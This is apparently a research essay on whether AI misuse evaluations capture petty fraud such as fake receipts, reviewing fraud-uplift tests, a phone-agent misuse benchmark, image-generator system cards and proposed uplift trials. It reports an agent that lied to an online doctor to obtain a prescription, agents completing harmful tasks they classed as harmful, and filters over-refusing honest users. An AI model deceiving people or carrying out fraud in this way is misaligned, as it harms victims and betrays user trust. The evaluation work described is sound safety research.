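In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) searched 373,024 posts and comments made between February 2018 and January 2026 in nine communities on Dread, a forum that users reach through the anonymity network Tor. Only 1,102 of these, or 0.30%, contained any of the AI terms they searched for. If AI had transformed fraud, one might expect people who regularly discuss fraud to mention AI often.

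Mentions of AI rose about twentyfold after ChatGPT's release, from 1.4 a month to 29.1. But 62% of them were in the hacking community, where AI terms appeared in about 1% of items. They appeared in 0.17% of items in the two communities devoted to fraud techniques, one of which is about refunds. Forter's statement that more than 80% of fraud attacks on retailers use AI seems hard to reconcile with this, although people may use a tool without discussing it.

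The search probably missed some of the discussion. Its terms included product names such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, and words such as "deepfake", but not "AI" on its own, so a post that said "just use AI for the photo" would not be counted. Dread is also a single forum, and an unlikely place to find casual misuse, because people need special software to reach it.

Even a perfect count of posts would partly measure AI's novelty. In the communities about stolen payment cards, where AI was rarely discussed, posts that mentioned it drew a median of eight comments, compared with four for other posts. In the hacking community, where AI was familiar, Sundriyal and colleagues found no clear difference. If people stop remarking on a tool once it becomes ordinary, the number of posts about it can level off while its use keeps growing.

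## Safety tests of AI models and whether they miss casual misuse

Surveys, company records and case reports detect misuse only after people have access to a model. AI companies and government institutes also run misuse evaluations, usually before release, to test how far a model could help someone cause harm. Every such evaluation simulates a threat actor, meaning a person or group who might misuse the model, even if nobody has specified who that is. An evaluation that simulates a gang or a weapons maker may reveal little about an employee who uses a model to fake a lunch receipt.

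### A government test of help with fraud

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has tested how much help text models give to fraudsters. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) studied three crimes: romance scams, identity theft, and impersonating a chief executive to make an employee transfer money. For each crime, they wrote requests from a lone criminal without technical skills, a lone criminal with them, and an organised group, and put these requests to 14 models.

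Each test conversation had 12 fixed prompts, which followed the crime from planning and research on the victim, through false identities and first contact, to avoiding detection and reaching more people. The user admitted a criminal purpose in half of the conversations and asked for the same things with a cover story, such as preparing a talk on security, in the rest. This produced 20,088 responses, and GPT-4.1 scored each from 1 to 6 on two scales that law enforcement experts helped write. One scale measures whether a criminal could use the material as it stands, and the other whether the response offers more than a web search.

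| Score | Usable material | Share | Information | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Refusal or generic information | 88.5% | Refusal or what a basic search would find | 67.5% |
| 3 | Drafts that need more work | 5.9% | Better organised than manual research | 25.0% |
| 4–6 | Ready to use, or better | 5.6% | Detailed guidance, or better | 7.5% |

Mai and colleagues conclude that text models give relatively little uplift for these crimes unless the user works hard to get around the safeguards. Experts judged from experience what a web search would have produced, and by their standard about a third of the responses did offer more. The study didn't measure uplift directly, because nobody tried to commit a fraud with or without AI or measured what a search would have produced.

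The averages also depend on which models the researchers tested. They list 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, and 17 of these use versions of Claude. When the user had a cover story, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest predicted score for usable material, 1.45. The highest score was 3.26, for a small version of Meta's Llama retrained not to refuse requests. Across the two "uncensored" models like this one, 22.5% of responses were ready to use. Since users can switch models, the figure for the most permissive model may matter more than the average.

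According to the AI Security Institute's own summary, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, the high-scoring responses came almost entirely from open-weight models with weak or missing guardrails. If every combination ran equally often, the two uncensored models produced about 1.5 of the 5.6 percentage points of ready-to-use material. For the summary to be right, ordinary open-weight models would have to account for most of the rest.

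The type of criminal made little difference to how helpful the AI models were. On the statistical model's scale, the gap between the most and least helpful AI models was about 14 times the gap between actor types. An unskilled individual therefore got much the same answers as an organised group, but the answers may not have been equally useful to both. A passable fake bank letter adds nothing for a gang that already has one, while it could be the only thing a beginner lacked.

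### From a long scam to a single receipt

A good opening message is a small part of the work in a romance scam, but someone who has an image of a fake receipt only needs to attach it to a claim. On the institute's scale for usable material, a receipt that needs no retouching would score at least 4. The scale for information hardly applies, since people already know what a receipt looks like.

The study also covered text only. The AI Security Institute notes that images, audio and video may give a different amount of uplift. Mai and colleagues say the results might differ for document forgery, because models have seen more documents in training. They describe forgery as a common fraud and cite a figure of 30% for the share of false bank account applications that involve it. The low scores for romance scams are therefore poor evidence that a chatbot would be unhelpful for forging a receipt.

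The effect of the cover story applies better to casual misuse. A cover story raised the predicted score by 0.86 points for usable material and 1.20 points for information. The change was largest for identity theft, where models refused almost everything if the user mentioned a crime but answered more fully when the same questions seemed to be about security research. Someone who wants a fake receipt doesn't need a cover story, because an honest request can look exactly the same. The scores for innocently framed prompts are therefore the better guide to casual misuse. The published averages are lower because they include the openly criminal prompts.

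All 14 models came out before 2026, and newer ones may behave differently. OpenAI writes in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, a report on the model's safety tests, that when the model works as an agent, it handles requests to commit fraud more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. So developers do test for fraud, but this comparison doesn't show how the model responds to a request for a single fake receipt.

### Agents that operate a phone

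Besides drawing the receipt, an agent could fill in the claim and send it. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested phone agents, which look at the screen and tap and type in ordinary apps as a person would. They took 144 misuse tasks from real violations in 34 official disclosures and matched each task to the rule it broke. They ran five agents on 50 of the tasks, using real phones and live apps. A reviewer approved every step and blocked the last harmful tap, such as the one that would have posted a comment.

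| Agent | Completed the task | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM-Phone | 96% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 14% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 78% | 20% |
| GUI-Owl 1.5 8B | 78% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6% | 76% |

The instructions were in plain language and used no tricks to get around safeguards. GUI-Owl, which runs on a single consumer graphics card, took 58 seconds per task, while the researchers needed 78 seconds by hand. The commercial agents were slower than a person and cost between 4 and 22 cents per task, but their user could do something else in the meantime. With such agents, each further attempt at petty fraud would take almost no effort.

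The benchmark barely covers petty deception. Harassment and abuse make up 38.1% of the tasks, unfair competition 15.8% and online fraud 11.5%. Unfair competition includes reviews that people post for their own business, which is close to casual misuse. The fraud category consists of schemes such as romance and investment scams, rebate scams and the impersonation of customer service staff. Its description mentions no fake receipts, refund claims or insurance claims. This follows from the selection method, which admitted a task only if an authority or the official media had published a case like it. The citrus shop in China, for example, lost too little for a fraud case, so it would not have supplied a published case.

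Some of the results are still relevant to petty fraud. Agents refused openly hostile tasks more often than tasks that looked ordinary. Given only the first instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 7.2% of harassment tasks but only 1.4% of fraud tasks. In a larger test on recorded screens, where an agent had to match a correct sequence of taps exactly, almost every agent did best on fraud, with a completion rate of up to 68%. Many of those tasks only involve sending a message or posting a phone number, and filing an expense claim looks at least as innocent.

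The tests also showed that a model may identify a task as harmful and do it anyway. Qwen3.5-Plus classified 93.1% of the tasks as harmful when asked to judge them, but it refused only 2.2% of such tasks at the first step when told to carry them out. A safety test that asks a model whether expense fraud is harmful would therefore be a poor guide to whether the model will help with it.

The case in the paper's title began with a request to buy products that can be combined into something highly toxic. One of them required a prescription. Claude Opus 4.8 invented a surgical wound, obtained the prescription from an online doctor and paid for the order, although the user hadn't asked it to lie. The purchase was serious, but the lie was very ordinary. This is a single case, but it shows that an agent can make up a fact because a form requires one, as expense claims do.

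### What tests of image generators count

Image generators are the tools that matter most for fake receipts and photos of damage. For its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts meant to produce images that break its rules. In the standard mode, 685 of the resulting images broke them, and automatic filters caught all but 27 of those. By this count, 99.1% of the prompts ended safely. The card doesn't break down the results by type of harm or mention false documents.

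OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, breaks its results down by nine groups of prompts, including sexual content, hate, self-harm and political images, but none is specifically for false documents. A forged receipt would fit best under "Nonviolent & Violent Wrongdoing". That group had the highest share of prompts that got a forbidden image past the filters, 2.86% for the main model compared with 1.09% overall. The published percentages are consistent with seven images out of 245 prompts, and six for the previous version. Counts that small can't show whether the new model is worse.

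The tests count images that violate OpenAI's policy, so even a rate of zero might not mean that the model refuses to forge receipts. In 2025 the company defended fake receipts as a matter of creative freedom. If its graders still consider them acceptable, they would mark even a perfect forgery as safe.

OpenAI's work on biology shows that it can test much more thoroughly when it takes a risk seriously. In April it asked a bioweapons expert to check whether the model's diagrams could help a novice make dangerous substances. The expert found that a few might, so OpenAI added a special filter and tested it on 772 images. In September it adapted its biology and hacking tests for an image model, which had to write its reasoning and answer inside a picture. A similar test for receipts would need a few hundred images and some experienced auditors.

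OpenAI announced version 2.5 on 8 September, and by 11 September an image of a convenience-store receipt made with it was attracting attention on X in Japan. *本物そっくり“AI生成レシート“が経費精算の脅威に* (梅林, 2026), an article on the news site ITmedia, quotes the software company Money Forward as saying that a business would find it hard to spot such an image unaided. Money Forward sells expense software, so it has an interest in saying this.

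Other developers describe their image tests in general terms. Google DeepMind writes that it tests its Nano Banana 2 generator for content safety, "including child safety, and representation". Outside groups test whether generators will produce some kinds of false document, mostly political ones. In December 2026, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* reported that ChatGPT's new image generator readily produced fake front pages of real newspapers with false stories about European leaders. A receipt is easier to draw than a front page, and it doesn't contain a politician's name that might trigger a filter.

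### Why developers test for other things

Most large developers have published a safety framework, a document that commits them to precautions if a model becomes too capable. For example, a company may limit access to verified users once a model passes a threshold in some area of risk. Nearly all frameworks set thresholds for two areas: cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model could become far better at casual misuse, such as forging receipts, without reaching either threshold.

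The frameworks are often vague about who might misuse a model, even in the areas they cover. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's thesis at Tsinghua University, collected every description of a threat actor in the frameworks of 12 developers. The start-up Magic gives an unusually precise description of a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million worth of computing on an attack. Amazon's description for weapons is "a non-subject matter expert", while Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe nobody. Zhang argues that without a stated actor, a test result can't be reliably interpreted or compared with another company's.

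To fix this, the thesis proposes that developers rate threat actors on six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. An employee who fakes a receipt would rate at or near the bottom on all six. The employee types a request into an ordinary chatbot, works alone on a phone or laptop, spends almost nothing and finishes within the day.

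The scheme has no attribute for how many such people there are. The omission makes sense for the thesis, which covers only weapons and cyberattacks, where one success can be a disaster. But for casual misuse, the number of people is most of the problem. A developer who ranked threat actors by these six attributes would put receipt forgers last, although there may be hundreds of thousands of them.

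Laws on advanced AI also focus on large-scale harm. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define it by deaths or very large losses. SB 53 also requires the harm to arise from a single incident, with a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Ten million fake receipts for $100 each would total $1 billion, but they would not meet this threshold because each would be a separate incident. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists systemic risks from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the closest of these to petty fraud, but it concerns influence over large populations or important decisions rather than the deception of individual clerks.

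### Should safety tests cover petty fraud?

The argument for including casual misuse in safety tests is that present tests score one response at a time and never multiply by the number of users. In the formula for harm, a score for usable material is at best a clue to the success rate, and it leaves out how many people try and how often. In the invented example with 10 million employees, suppose AI raises participation and attempts but leaves the quality of the fakes unchanged, so 60% still succeed. The yearly loss rises from $12 million to $27 million, but a test that compared the fakes would find no difference. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier* made the same point in 2025. Even if checkers catch the same share of fakes as before, more fakes will get past them when people submit more.

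Mai and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They cite an earlier argument that capability tests can misjudge a risk because they ignore falling costs, lower barriers to entry and scale. Their own test has a stage called scaling, but it concerns one criminal who wants to reach more victims. Such a test would give the same result whether one person cheated once or a hundred thousand people each did.

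However, test designers have good reason to put severe, irreversible harm first, and it would be hard to justify moving experts from that work to casual misuse such as fake lunch receipts. The tests for severe harm are still far from finished. Zhang reports that in February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

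Petty fraud leaves traces after a model is released, so a company that underestimates it can change its filters later. This is a reasonable argument for testing a hosted chatbot less strictly in advance. It is weaker for an open-weight model, which the developer can't recall or monitor. It also depends on somebody measuring petty fraud after release, and no AI company seems to have published a rate for it.

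Developers can point to ordinary rules that already forbid petty fraud. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* refers to a policy against illicit activities, misrepresentation and misleading conduct, which covers a false expense claim. But these rules don't measure how often people break them or how often the model helps. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, chatbots nearly always carried out requests to cheat fully with dice, whatever their makers' policies said about dishonesty.

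A stricter model would also refuse some requests from honest users. Sun and colleagues tested a simple defence in which a model first judges whether a request is harmful. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the defence missed 3.5% of the misuse tasks and wrongly flagged 9.0% of 144 ordinary phone tasks. With a much smaller model as the judge, it missed no misuse tasks but wrongly flagged 11.1% of the ordinary ones.

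With error rates like these, a filter for receipt requests could refuse more honest users than cheats. Suppose a chatbot gets 100,000 requests for a receipt, 5% of them from people who mean to cheat. A filter with the error rates of GPT-5.4 would stop about 4,800 of the 5,000 cheats, along with 8,550 designers, trainers and other honest users. Almost two thirds of the refusals would go to honest users. The real share could well be higher, because honest and dishonest requests for a receipt look much more alike than the tasks in that test. Developers do watch for this kind of error; Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, for example, has a separate measure for unjustified refusals.

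This is a good argument against automatic refusal, but not against measurement. A developer that knew how well its receipts fooled auditors could respond in other ways, such as helping expense software recognise its images. OpenAI already adds hidden data and an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind to images from version 2.5. A test could check how many convincing fakes still carry the watermark after someone takes a screenshot.

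On balance, petty fraud doesn't need the same scrutiny as biological weapons, and it would be hard to justify delaying a release over it. But developers could run a much cheaper test before each release. They could ask the old and new models for 200 fake receipts each, mix these with genuine ones, and pay a few auditors to pick out the fakes. This would show whether the fakes were getting better, but measuring how much AI adds to what people could do without it would take an experiment with human participants.

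### A trial with and without AI

Researchers who study biological weapons already run experiments called human uplift trials. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which novices with several AI models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only internet search.

Fraud research has made some of the necessary measurements. Mai and colleagues mention a study by Heiding and Lermen in which phishing emails written by AI deceived 11% of the older volunteers who received them. This measures success with real people, but calculating uplift would also require a matching figure for emails written without AI. The dice experiments by Köbis and colleagues compared people with and without a machine, but they measured willingness to cheat and didn't require anyone to produce a convincing fake.

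A trial of fake receipts could combine the two. Researchers would recruit adults with no training in design or photo editing and give each one an hour to produce proof of a $40 lunch that never took place, at a fictional restaurant for which the researchers have made a website. One group could use any AI tool, and the other could use anything else, including receipt templates and photo editors, because those are the methods that AI replaces.

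Professional claims handlers would then decide which receipts to pay. They would see the fakes among a much larger number of genuine receipts, without knowing how many were fake or that the study was about AI, because handlers who expect half the receipts to be forged will be far more suspicious than on an ordinary working day. They should earn a bonus for both correct approvals and correct rejections, so that they don't profit from approving or rejecting everything. Each handler should see equal numbers of fakes from both groups, because some handlers are stricter than others.

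Suppose the handlers would accept 30% of the fakes made without AI and 45% of those made with it. The trial would need about 163 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with the usual two-sided 5% limit on false positives. People who give up should count as failures. Excluding them would leave only the most skilful members of the group without AI, and the trial would underestimate how much AI adds. The trial could also record how long each person took, to measure how much effort a chatbot saves.

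This design would measure how often people succeed when researchers tell them to cheat. To measure how many people choose to cheat, researchers would have to leave them free to decide. They might pay people for an online task and offer to refund a drink from a certain café if they submit a receipt. The café's till records would later show which receipts were false. The task website would include an image generator for one group but not for the other. If 1% of people cheat without the generator and 1.5% cheat with it, a trial with the same power would need about 7,750 people in each group.

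A rise in acceptance from 30% to 45% and a rise in attempts from 1% to 1.5% would each increase the total loss by half, but the second takes nearly 48 times as many people to detect. Researchers with a limited budget will therefore tend to learn whether AI makes better fakes, but not whether it makes more people try.

Researchers could use fewer participants by choosing a setting where cheating is common. If 20% of people cheated without AI and 30% with it, again a rise of half, about 294 people per group would be enough. But as with the dice games, AI may have a different effect on people who could lose their jobs for cheating.

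A trial of participation also raises an ethical problem that the trial of success avoids. The researchers would have to hide the study's purpose, because people who know it is about fraud will behave better than usual. Afterwards, the researchers would owe participants an explanation and a promise that nobody who cheated would suffer for it.

The hardest part may be keeping AI away from the comparison group. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Zhang cites, warns that estimates of added risk need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish. Researchers can watch people's screens for an hour in the trial of success, but in the trial of participation, watching would itself discourage cheating. Anyone in that trial's comparison group could use a phone to ask a chatbot for a receipt. If that raised the group's cheating rate from 1% to 1.25%, the trial would need about 34,000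 people per group to detect the remaining difference.
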